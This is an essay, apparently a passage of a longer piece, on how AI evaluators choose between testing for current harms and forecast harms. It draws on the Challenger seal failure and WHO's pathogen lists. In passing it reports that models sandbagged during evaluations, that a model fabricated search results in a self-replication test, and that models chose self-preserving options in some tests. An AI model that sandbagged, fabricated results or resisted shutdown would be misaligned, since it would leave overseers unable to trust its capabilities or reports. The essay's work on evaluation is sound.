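# When to test AI systems for failures that have not yet happened

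## Two ways of choosing what to test an AI system for

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it tends to behave. The companies that build large AI models run evaluations before they release a model and, increasingly, during training and after release. Government institutes and independent research groups also run evaluations. The results help a company decide whether to release a model, who gets to use it and what safeguards go with it.

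A general-purpose model can write software, discuss an illness, keep a lonely person company for months or operate a computer on its own, and it can fail in many ways in each role. Nobody can test for every failure, so testers need a rule for what to test first. They can start with the failures that already harm people, or with failures that nobody has seen yet but that forecasters expect of more capable systems.

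### What testers measure, and with what means

A failure mode is a specific way in which a system can cause harm, such as flattering a user into a bad decision. To judge how likely a failure mode is, testers look at the system's capability, which is what it can do when someone makes it try, and its propensity, which is what it tends to do when left to act. A model may be able to write a working computer virus but never write one unasked, so capability and propensity need separate tests. Testing capability also requires elicitation, the effort to bring out a system's full ability with better prompts, extra training or access to tools. If testers put too little effort into elicitation, a dangerous model can appear harmless.

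The methods differ a good deal in cost. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the main ones in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with standard scoring, usually automated, so that testers can compare models over time. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and look for weaknesses. A controlled trial measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI system than without it. One group gets the model, another gets only web search, and the testers compare how many steps of, say, a laboratory protocol each group completes.

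Developers have the deepest access to their own models and run their own tests. Britain also has a government body for this work, the AI Security Institute. The independent groups are small and work for short periods. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single month. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that staff from four outside organisations would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six people will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. Transluce, another of the four, has six weeks to review OpenAI's existing tests of deception, manipulation and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with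 OpenAI*.

Access is also scarce. Until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that this is too late to catch problems that arise during training or internal use. OpenAI's chief executive had spoken of "employee level" access, but many safety researchers told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the company's new programme falls far short of that promise.

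If six people spend four months testing an AI system for subversion, they can't use that time to test it for fraud or emotional dependence. Every testing plan, however well funded, involves choices like this, even if nobody writes them down.

### The turn to extreme risks in 2023

The first widely used tests of large language models rarely raised such a conflict, because they mostly measured faults that users could already run into, such as gender and racial bias, false answers, toxicity (abusive or hateful output) and the recitation of copyrighted text. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed adding tests for extreme risks. The group, which included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, defined "extreme" as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the political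 order. They observed that very few existing evaluations tested for harm on that scale.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" lists nine dangerous capabilities: hacking, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, awareness of being tested, and spreading copies of itself. It recommends pairing tests for these capabilities with tests of a model's propensity to cause harm, which it calls alignment evaluations. As a rule of thumb, it says developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it acted against its developer's intent.

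Under the plan, developers would test weaker models before a large training run to try to forecast how the planned model would score, then test at regular intervals during the run. Alarming results would be a reason to delay or pause. These are tests for failures that have not happened, and in 2023 the evidence that they were urgent was partly opinion. Shevlane and colleagues cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey shows that the worry was common among people who know the field, but it is weak evidence of how likely such a catastrophe is.

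One such test, in early 2023, examined whether a language model could copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The testers gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a server, some tools and a small programming job on its own control software. The model searched a file, got an empty result, and then wrote a summary of made-up matches. It posed no threat, but the testers wanted to see how far it got through the necessary steps and how many of its mistakes a human would have to correct before it succeeded.

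### The two rules, and the best case for each

Prevalence is how often a failure currently occurs in systems people are using, measured per use or per user. The two measures can give different rates. OpenAI reports possible signs of emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly active users but 0.03% of messages (cited in Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

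Prevalence-driven prioritization means testing first for the failures that cause the most harm today. Severity counts as well as frequency, so a rare failure that ruins lives can rank above a common annoyance. The best argument for this rule is that these failures have already happened, so testers can count and study them, then count again after a fix to see whether it worked. The failures also harm real people, and a team owes those people a good reason if it tests for a hypothetical harm first.

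The counts are less reliable than they look, though. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards recorded about 2,700 in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, and had passed the 2025 total by August 2026. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports these numbers but warns that software collects and sorts the records from media reports, so growth in the records need not mean equal growth in harm. The records will over-represent harms that interest journalists, and may miss a slow harm that nobody reports.

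Forecast-driven prioritization means testing first for the failures that forecasters expect to cause the most harm once systems become more capable. Testers usually start with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a harm would come about and who or what would cause it. They then identify the steps an AI system would have to perform or make easier, and build tests for those. To estimate when AI systems will be able to do this, they extrapolate trends or ask experts. One method is the Delphi survey, in which experts answer separately, see the group's anonymous answers, and answer again.

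The best argument for this rule is lead time, the time needed to build a test and a working safeguard. Some safeguards take longer to build than the harm takes to spread, and in those cases a team that waits for the first victims will be too late to contain it. A team following the prevalence rule would always wait, because a failure with no recorded cases scores zero, even though the absence of cases may prove very little. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They could add them in time only because somebody had built the tests earlier.

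Forecasts can be wrong, in which case the team has wasted months while known harms continued. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on the prompt, attached tools and surrounding software. It adds that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

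Combining both rules into one score can leave testers unable to decide which risk to work on first. The World Internet Conference sorts risks by urgency and potential consequences, where urgency combines the harm already occurring, the speed at which it spreads and the time left to intervene. The scheme is useful for deciding what kind of response a risk needs, from quick containment to safeguards before release. But a fraud that hits thousands of people every week and a weapon that needs a year of preparation can both count as urgent, for opposite reasons, and the scheme sets no numerical thresholds for deciding which of them should get the testing staff.

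### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe the same conflict for governments and call it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks comes slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or even do damage, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society unprotected. Better testing alone does not solve the problem, because of what they call an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict what a model does in real use.

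The dilemma is milder for testers than for legislators. A mistaken law binds everyone and is hard to repeal, whereas an unnecessary test takes some months of work to build and can be dropped. Testers can also start small. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, suggest that evaluators begin with cheap, unintrusive tests and move to expensive ones only if the results give them reason to. Their example is testing whether a model can find unknown flaws in software. A cheap test shows the model the piece of code that contains the flaw. If the model fails even with this help, it is very unlikely to succeed against a real target, so the evaluators can stop. If it passes, they have learned little about the danger and need a more realistic and expensive test.

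This is a good answer, but it assumes that a cheap test exists for the failure in question. If nobody has seen the failure, someone must first decide to build that test. It also assumes that the model performs as well as it can. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models underperformed (or "sandbagged") during evaluations. A model that does this can appear incapable at the first stage. The main limitation is that Mougan and colleagues address how deeply to test for a given risk, not which risks to test for. Bengio and colleagues list that choice among the open challenges for policymakers.

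### Ranking by expected harm

Safety engineers define risk by the probability and severity of a harm, as Ziosi and colleagues explain. This standard definition lets them rank different kinds of danger and allocate resources accordingly. In the simplest version, they multiply probability by severity to get the expected harm, which is the average harm over many imagined repetitions of the same situation.

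A small group of researchers has tried to rank missing AI benchmarks in this way. They took a table of more than thirty hazards from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, a French AI safety organisation, with a rough probability and a severity score for a middling version of each. Multiplied together, these gave the expected severity. The researchers then judged, from 0 to 10, how well existing tests cover each hazard, and multiplied the expected severity by the distance from 10. The result is meant as the value of a new benchmark. Some of their figures:

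| Hazard | Probability | Severity | Expected severity | Coverage | Need for a new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo chambers created by recommendation systems | 75% | 30 | 22.5 | 0 | 225 |
| Concentration of power in AI companies | 65% | 20 | 13 | 0 | 130 |
| Autonomous weapons | 80% | 20 | 16 | 3 | 112 |
| Gradual loss of human control | 60% | 50 | 30 | 7 | 90 |
| Easier access to weapons of mass destruction | 25% | 90 | 22.5 | 8 | 45 |

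Echo chambers and weapons of mass destruction have the same expected severity. They are at opposite ends of the table only because of their coverage scores. Weapons get an 8 based on one benchmark, WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions. Bengio and colleagues warn that models can often answer such questions by shortcuts. If the score were 3 instead, the need for a new weapons benchmark would rise from 45 to 157.5 and move to second place. The researchers who assigned the coverage scores call them subjective, but readers can see which number determines the result and dispute it, which they can't do with most rankings.

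Developers make similar choices in private. Many publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangers they test for and what they do when a model crosses a threshold. A review of these documents, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave one developer 25% for how it identifies severe and probable risks. The developer says it prioritizes the most urgent catastrophic outcomes, but it does not publish the full list of scenarios or the probability and severity scores of those it set aside, so outsiders cannot tell how close those scenarios came to being included.

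The benchmark ranking does not account for whether a test takes a week or a year to build, or whether a harm is already under way or may arrive in a decade.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are made up, and only their proportions matter. A team can start one project this year. Failure A is common and causes 10,000 units of harm a month. One month of work reduces this by 30%, or 3,000 units a month, which prevents 33,000 units of harm over the remaining eleven months.

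Failure B has never occurred. It has a 10% chance of appearing within the year and would cost 1,000,000 units. A safeguard would halve the cost but takes nine months to build. Let B, if it comes at all, come with a new generation of models near the end of the year, when a safeguard begun today would be ready. The average saving is then

0.10 × 1,000,000 × 0.5 = 50,000 units.

By this calculation B comes first, even though the team's work on it will save nothing in nine years out of ten. This order is not very stable, because it depends on the chance of B. The safeguard saves 500,000 units if B appears, so the two projects are equal when the chance of B times 500,000 is 33,000, which happens at 6.6%. Below that, the team should work on A.

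The timing of B matters as much as its probability. If B is equally likely to happen in any month, three quarters of the risk falls before the safeguard is ready, and the average saving drops to 12,500 units, far less than the saving from fixing A. The team could also spend those nine months fixing other failures. If there are eight more like A, fixing one a month for nine months saves 189,000 units by the end of the year, nearly four times the expected saving from B. The case for B is therefore strongest when a team is starting to run out of quick, easy fixes for known failures.

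Now suppose that the safeguard against B takes two weeks instead of nine months, and that B has a precursor, meaning an easier ability or a milder event that appears before the dangerous one. Suppose also that the precursor is a milder event that causes a loss of 10,000 units and comes at least a month ahead. The team can then work on A and turn to B only if the precursor appears. It keeps nearly all of the 33,000 units from A and the average 50,000 from B, while waiting carries a 10% chance of losing 10,000 units, or 1,000 on average. If the safeguard took nine months, the same month of warning would leave the team eight months short, and it would lose the whole 50,000.

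A forecast of great harm justifies early work only if there is also a long lead time or no dependable precursor. Testers can often investigate these conditions, which depend on engineering and on the order in which abilities appear, even when they cannot agree on how probable the harm is.

### The objection that nobody knows the probabilities

The argument above depends on the 10% figure, and two of the best-known critics of AI forecasting, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, deny that anyone can supply such a figure. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that a sound probability comes either from a record of similar events, as with car insurance, or from an exact model of the process, as in poker. Catastrophic AI risks have neither, they argue, which leaves only personal judgments that often differ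 by orders of magnitude. In the example, a chance of 0.1% instead of 10% would cut the expected saving from 50,000 units to 500, so the argument is not much of a guide if its conclusion depends on which forecaster one asks.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the rest of the calculation. They argue that it can be unclear whether a policy will reduce or increase risk overall, since a measure against one risk can worsen another, and that people disagree about how to weigh the outcomes. They would rather invest in resilience, which they define, following earlier writers on technology, as a system's capacity to deal with harm. This includes advance work that would help in many different futures, such as better defences for critical infrastructure, early warning systems, duties to report incidents, and protection for whistleblowers. They also complain that safety research concentrates on harmful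 capabilities and that the field knows strikingly little about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI.

In the example, a resilient safeguard is one worth having even if B never comes. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders, for instance, hinders anyone who wants to make a pathogen, with or without AI. The strongest part of their case is that the dispute over the 10% matters much less where such a safeguard exists.

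The case against forecast-driven testing is weaker, partly because they define a speculative risk as one that may or may not be zero, where further observation could tell us which. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the matter. But somebody has to make the measurements, and a capability test is roughly that kind of measurement for a threat model, though less conclusive. A team that declines to state a probability still implies one by its choice of work. If it works on A rather than B, it acts as though the chance of B were below 6.6%.

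Other critics dispute the assumption that there will be time to react. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from a group that forecasts very rapid progress, disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly through the economy. Slow spread favours the prevalence rule, because failures then show up while the damage is still small. In a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves grant that slow spread does not limit misuse, because an attacker need not go through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology.

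The follow-up responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the labour market but not their view of safety. He points to hacking and biological risks, and argues that some products should be kept off the market because AI, unlike earlier technologies, has dangers that can surprise even its developers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such restrictions have serious drawbacks, tend to escalate and would not hold for long, because freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones. They are much more favourable to testing before release, which if done well could give defenders more time to prepare, though only a few months by their own estimate. Work on a safeguard that takes nine months to build would therefore still have to start on the basis of a forecast, before a test shows anything alarming.

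## The Challenger launch and what a clean record can show

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a record of similar events as a sound basis for a probability. By January 1986 NASA had such a record for the space shuttle, which had flown 24 times in less than five years and brought every crew home. On 28 January the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds into the 25th flight, and all seven people on board died. Engineers had warned against the launch the night before. They had to argue against a run of successes, and nobody in the discussion had worked out how little those successes proved.

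### What NASA knew about the seals

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters out of segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings to keep the hot gas inside. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident concluded that the seals in one joint of the right booster had failed.

NASA and Thiokol had not expected any hot gas to reach the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, it burned 0.053 inches into one of them, and six later flights came back with damaged seals. The Presidential Commission found that the two organisations responded by raising the amount of damage they considered acceptable. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as one without a backup, because tests had shown that the second ring could lose contact as the pressure rose. From July 1985 the problem formally blocked every launch unless a manager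 waived the restriction, and the manager in charge waived it six times in a row.

In January 1985, a shuttle launched after several days of exceptional cold. Thiokol calculated that the seals were at 53°F at launch, although the air had warmed to 64°F. Gas had got past the main ring in two joints and left a coal-black deposit. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, suspected that the cold had stiffened the rubber, making the rings slow to close the gap. His colleague Arnie Thompson checked this by squeezing a ring between two plates, drawing the plates slightly apart and timing how long the ring took to regain contact. At 100°F it never lost contact. At 75°F it took 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F more than ten minutes. But the evidence was mixed, according to Robison, Hoeker and Young (2002), who wrote their account of the case with Boisjoly. The rings held in four ground firings with the seals at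 47 to 50°F.

The seals had hurt nobody, so they would have come near the bottom of a list of NASA's problems ranked by past harm, but near the top of one ranked by the harm the engineers forecast. In the engineers' threat model, cold rubber would close the gap too slowly and gas would burn past the first ring. The second ring would already have lost contact, so flame would break through the side of the booster. The obvious test was to fire a full-size motor with its joints as cold as they might be on a launch day. In 1980 a review committee had asked for firings with the propellant at temperatures down to 40°F, but NASA replied that its existing and planned tests were enough. Thiokol's engineers had no experimental results on how the seals behaved near freezing.

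### The night before the launch

The forecast for the morning of 28 January was about 31°F. In a telephone conference the evening before, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch with the seals below 53°F, the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. According to testimony before the Presidential Commission, one NASA manager said he was appalled by the advice, and another objected that it could keep the shuttle on the ground until April. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the leak at 53°F had been much worse, but he couldn't quantify the danger when asked.

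Thiokol's managers then conferred for half an hour, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. Bob Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, testified that they had always had to show that the booster was ready to fly, but that evening they found themselves trying to prove that it would fail, and could not.

The flight records contained better evidence than anyone used. The participants compared temperatures only for the seven flights with seal damage, which took place at 53 to 75°F and show no clear trend. Including the 17 undamaged flights reveals one. All four flights at 63°F or below had seal damage, compared with only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If damage were unrelated to temperature, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300.

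According to the statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), people left out the flights without damage because they felt these contributed no information about the effect of temperature. Cherry, in *Challenger*, a handout for statistics students, wonders whether the participants would have seen the trend anyway if the flight at 75°F had affected one ring instead of two. Simonoff (1999) notes that this was also the only damaged flight on which gas had blown past the rings without burning into the rubber.

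Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a curve relating temperature to seal damage, using the 23 earlier flights whose seals could be inspected. They used it to estimate that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13% at 31°F, compared with roughly 2% at 60°F. An expected-harm calculation would have clearly favored delaying the launch until the weather warmed up.

### What 24 clean flights can prove

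NASA's managers estimated the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while its working engineers estimated it at about 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that at the managers' rate NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for mature designs, and that special care could bring the rate a little under 1 in 100. NASA officials objected that these rockets had carried no crew, and that a vehicle with people on board was necessarily more reliable.

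The 24 flights without a loss could not show whether the risk per flight was 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000, because a clean record was likely either way. At 1 in 100, the chance of a clean record is 0.99 to the 24th power, or 79%, and at 1 in 100,000 it is almost 100%. Even a risk of 1 in 25 would produce a clean record 38% of the time.

Statisticians can turn this reasoning round and ask how high the risk could be, given the record. Suppose that each trial fails with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, they reject any value of *p* that would make so clean a record less than 5% likely. The highest value that remains satisfies

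(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The "rule of three" puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failure. For the shuttle's 24 flights, the bound is 12.5%, or 11.7% without the approximation, so the record was compatible with losing one flight in eight or nine. NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss to support the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 this way.

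The true failure rate may be far below this bound. Someone who knows nothing else about the system can get a single estimate from Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. For the shuttle, this gives 1 in 26, or about 4%.

The same arithmetic applies to AI systems. If a model answers 10,000 test prompts without one dangerous answer, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At 100 million uses a day, that would be 30,000 failures a day. Testers would need 300 million clean prompts to show, with the same confidence, that the model will fail no more than once a day. When nobody has seen a failure among users, a clean test may be most of the evidence testers have about it.

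### When the conditions change

More trials can make up for a short record, but only if the next trial resembles the earlier ones. The rule of three assumes the failure rate stays the same. If NASA had flown another 1,000 times at 70°F without a loss, the bound on the failure rate would have dropped to 0.3%, but those flights would have added no information about a launch at 31°F.

This problem affects the 13% estimate too. The earlier flights took place at 53 to 81°F, and *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data* (Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz, 2008) calls the step down to 31°F an "enormous extrapolation" for which the usual curve-fitting is poorly suited. Two curves can fit the earlier flights about equally well and still give very different risks at 31°F. *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks* (Fygenson, 2008) argues that data cannot settle which model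 holds outside the range they cover.

Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz fill the gap in the data with experts' judgments of how strongly cold affects the seals, while Fygenson lets the decision maker choose how pessimistic the model should be. A test under the new conditions would be better than either. Thompson's plate experiment was a crude test of this kind. It went no lower than 50°F, but it gave a physical reason to expect the seals to perform worse in the cold.

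The conditions AI systems work in often change. A company may take a model that used to answer questions, connect it to other software and let it work alone for hours. Attackers find new methods, and users attempt harder things as models improve. A model's year without incidents as a chatbot is weak evidence about how it will behave with access to a company's servers.

### Forecasting rare failures from near misses

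When the only problem is too few trials, testers can do better by estimating each prompt's chance of getting a dangerous answer than by collecting millions of prompts. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt it refuses today may get a dangerous answer once in a million attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A test that tries each prompt once and records pass or fail doesn't measure this probability, much as a list of safe landings doesn't show how deeply the gas had burned into the seals.

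Testers first measure the elicitation probability of each prompt in a small sample. They can run the prompt many times or, with less computation, calculate how likely the model is to produce one particular dangerous answer. They then take the ten highest values, since much of the risk in large-scale use comes from the few worst prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used for events such as record floods, gives a formula for how the highest value grows with the sample size. In Jones and colleagues' version, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold. The testers fit this formula to their ten values and extend it to the number of prompts they expect after release.

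Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking at this rate, the worst of 10,000 prompts would produce a dangerous answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. Testers who tried each of 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no failures.

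Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write up to 100,000 prompts for each substance so that they could compare forecasts with real results. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the models and sample sizes in their main experiment, the share was 72%. The more dangerous error is a forecast that is too low, which happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the whole sample.

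The researchers also gave a model thousands of different role descriptions and forecast the highest chance that any one description would lead it to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving option in multiple-choice questions. These forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, though a model may behave differently in open-ended work.

A factor of ten is a wide margin of error, since a rate forecast as 1 in 1,000 may turn out to be 1 in 100, but the forecast is still much more informative than a row of passed tests. Scale is a larger limitation. The biggest simulated deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the test sample, while popular models handle billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue that far but have not checked.

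The method does not solve the problem of changed conditions, because it assumes that prompts in real use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of prompts, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt to a model and that people use models in new ways. A small trial release can supply realistic prompts, but those prompts go out of date. Developers could also repeat the forecast continuously on live traffic, as Jones and colleagues suggest. They would then notice a change sooner, but only after the new kinds of prompts start arriving.

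NASA also had a fitted curve. Feynman criticised it for resting on adjusted numbers rather than an understanding of how the gas attacked the rubber. The predicted maximum was 0.090 inches of erosion, but a ring lost 0.171 inches on a flight in April 1985. Jones and colleagues have checked their curve much more carefully, but only against more prompts of the same kind.

### Whether the warning was clear at the time

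Anyone who knows how the launch ended can easily see the warning. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of its Marshall Space Flight Center, describes the commission as having found a failure to prevent a "predictable accident". Edward Tufte, a specialist in statistical graphics, argued that one good chart of damage against temperature would have stopped the launch.

Robison and colleagues reply that the engineers could not have drawn that chart because they had seal temperatures for only two flights, the ones at 53°F and 75°F. Boisjoly had asked for launch temperatures and other data in September 1985 and received none of it. The damage had also appeared in different joints and at different points around them, and there were other possible causes, including the putty that shielded the rings and a change in the pressure of the leak check. Boisjoly's part in this reply gives it an obvious bias,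 but it is a convincing defence of the engineers. It is a much weaker defence of the managers. Even without a chart of the trend, the engineers advised against the launch because nobody had flown in such cold, and everyone in the conference could understand that reason.

Hindsight also makes it easy to overlook warnings about failures that did not happen. Feynman found that standards had slipped in a similar way for the shuttle's main engines. Turbine blades had cracked, and officials had repeatedly reinterpreted the rules so that the engines could fly. Engineers at Marshall estimated the chance of an engine failure at 1 in 300, while the managers above them estimated it at 1 in 100,000. In 1985, someone could reasonably have named the engines as the shuttle's most dangerous flaw, yet all three worked properly on Challenger's last flight. If the risk from the seals was 13%, that launch had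 about a seven in eight chance of success. Had it succeeded, NASA would have counted a 25th clean flight as evidence against Boisjoly's warning.

But on the night of 27 January, the engineers knew that the engines would run much as they had before, while the seals would have to work in colder conditions than on any earlier flight. They also knew that there was a physical reason to expect the seals to do worse in the cold, and that a delay would avoid the danger. They knew this without a figure for the risk, and the decision did not require a ranking of every flaw in the shuttle.

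## The World Health Organization's two lists of diseases

The World Health Organization (WHO) advises governments and funders on more diseases than anyone can study at once, so it sets priorities with two separate lists. The endemic list covers diseases that circulate regularly in a population and is based mainly on the harm they do now. The epidemic list covers diseases that could cause an international emergency, including one that nobody has identified yet. Tuberculosis is among the top ten on the endemic list in every region but is not on the epidemic list. The Nipah virus, which is highly lethal but has caused only small outbreaks, is on the epidemic list but not the endemic one.

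### How WHO ranks endemic diseases

The endemic list is a guide to which new vaccines the world needs most. WHO drew it up with multi-criteria decision analysis, a method in which people score the options on several criteria, decide how much each criterion should count, and add up the results.

*Identifying WHO global priority endemic pathogens for vaccine research and development* (Hasso-Agopsowicz, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team narrowed more than 150 pathogens (organisms that cause disease) to 26. To be included, a pathogen generally needed a candidate vaccine or antibody already in human trials and an existing strategy against its disease that called for vaccine research, though WHO's regional advisers could add others. The team dropped pathogens for which a good enough vaccine exists.

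They then scored the 26 on eight criteria:

- deaths in children under five
- deaths in everyone older
- years lived with disability
- social and economic burden per case
- disruption from outbreaks
- contribution to inequity
- contribution to antimicrobial resistance, the spread of germs that drugs no longer kill
- lack of other ways to prevent or treat the disease

The team rated each pathogen on each criterion at one of five levels, from very low to very high, separately for each of WHO's six regions. For deaths and disability, it used estimates for 2019. For the other five criteria, three analysts judged the published evidence and outside experts reviewed their scores.

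The weights came from a survey of health officials, doctors and other specialists. Each question described two imaginary pathogens on two criteria and asked which should get a vaccine first. For example, one might kill many small children but add little to drug resistance, while the other did the reverse. Software used each participant's choices to work out how much each criterion mattered to them. Because the pathogens were imaginary, it was harder for participants to favour a disease they worked on. The team had 273 usable responses from people working in 89 countries.

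A pathogen with the highest level on all eight criteria would score 100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that very high child deaths add 18 points and medium child deaths add 8, while very high drug resistance adds 15 and medium resistance adds 6. A pathogen with very high child deaths and medium resistance then gets 24 points from these two criteria, and one with medium child deaths and very high resistance gets 23. The other six criteria add points in the same way. The ten pathogens with the highest totals in each region form its regional list, and the six regional lists together contain 17 pathogens. Five are on every list: the tuberculosis bacterium, HIV, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, *Staphylococcus aureus* and the strains of *E. coli* that infect people outside the gut. Six others are on only one list.

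In five of the six regions, child deaths had the largest average weight, between 14.0% and 18.6%, and drug resistance came second. These weights are not far from the 12.5% that each of the eight criteria would have if all counted equally, so the ranking depends mostly on the scores. About two thirds of the participants cared most about resistance and outbreaks and the rest cared most about deaths, but either group alone would have produced nearly the same list. Leaving out any one criterion also changes little, since 13 of the 17 pathogens stay on the list whichever criterion is removed. The ranking of AI benchmarks described earlier was much less stable, since a single coverage score could overturn it.

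People who disagree about values can therefore still agree on this ranking, as long as they accept the data. Hasso-Agopsowicz and colleagues acknowledge that the data are limited for many poorer countries and predate COVID-19.

They excluded emerging diseases because these need different criteria. A disease with hardly any cases would get the lowest level for deaths and disability, however dangerous it might become. Similarly, Gouglas and Marsh (2019), in *Prioritizing investments in new vaccines against epidemic infectious diseases*, avoid an older ranking method based on the burden of disease because epidemic diseases strike too sporadically and unpredictably for it.

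### From Ebola to "Disease X"

WHO started the epidemic list in 2015, while West Africa was suffering the largest Ebola epidemic on record. The list was meant to speed up work on vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests for dangerous diseases that lacked them. An early version named 11 diseases. The 2018 version included Ebola, Lassa fever, Nipah, Zika and two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, along with "Disease X", a placeholder for a serious epidemic caused by a pathogen not yet known to infect people.

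Researchers can't make a vaccine against a blank entry, but it is a reason to fund methods that they could adapt quickly to any new pathogen. Less than two years later, COVID-19 appeared, caused by a new coronavirus related to the one behind SARS. WHO added it to the list in early 2020. Although WHO had not named this virus before, it had named the right family, and vaccine developers could build on years of work on the virus's relatives.

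Disease X was at a disadvantage in funding decisions. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a vaccine fund set up in 2016, invited proposals for vaccines against Lassa fever, MERS and Nipah. Gouglas and Marsh helped it score each project on how likely it was to produce a useful vaccine for the named disease and how likely its technology was to work against unknown pathogens. CEPI's scientific advisers sometimes departed from the scores, partly because they put more emphasis on the named disease. This is understandable, since they could judge a Lassa vaccine against a real disease. The projects also needed four to six years just to get through the second of the usual three phases of human trials.

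### Priority pathogens, prototypes and Pathogen X

The latest revision, WHO's *Pathogens prioritization* (2024), is much larger. More than 200 scientists reviewed 1,652 pathogens in 28 viral families and one group of bacteria. Each family had its own panel. Panel members first excluded pathogens with very little epidemic potential, then answered a Delphi survey about how each remaining pathogen spreads, how ill it makes people and what vaccines or treatments exist. They also rated each pathogen's risk of causing an international emergency from 1 to 5, or answered that there was too little data. In May 2024 a committee compared the panels' results and settled the final list.

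A "priority pathogen" is one that could cause such an emergency, based on what scientists already know about it. There are more than 30, counting each subtype of influenza separately.

A "prototype pathogen" is one that researchers study to learn about its whole family. Related viruses often have similar structures, so what researchers learn by making a vaccine against one may help them make a vaccine against another. Some families need several prototypes. The flaviviruses have four (dengue, Zika, West Nile and tick-borne encephalitis), because different mosquitoes spread some members of the family and ticks spread others. The experts chose mpox and vaccinia for the family that includes smallpox, partly because vaccinia is much safer to handle. They chose no prototypes for bacteria, which they considered too different from one another.

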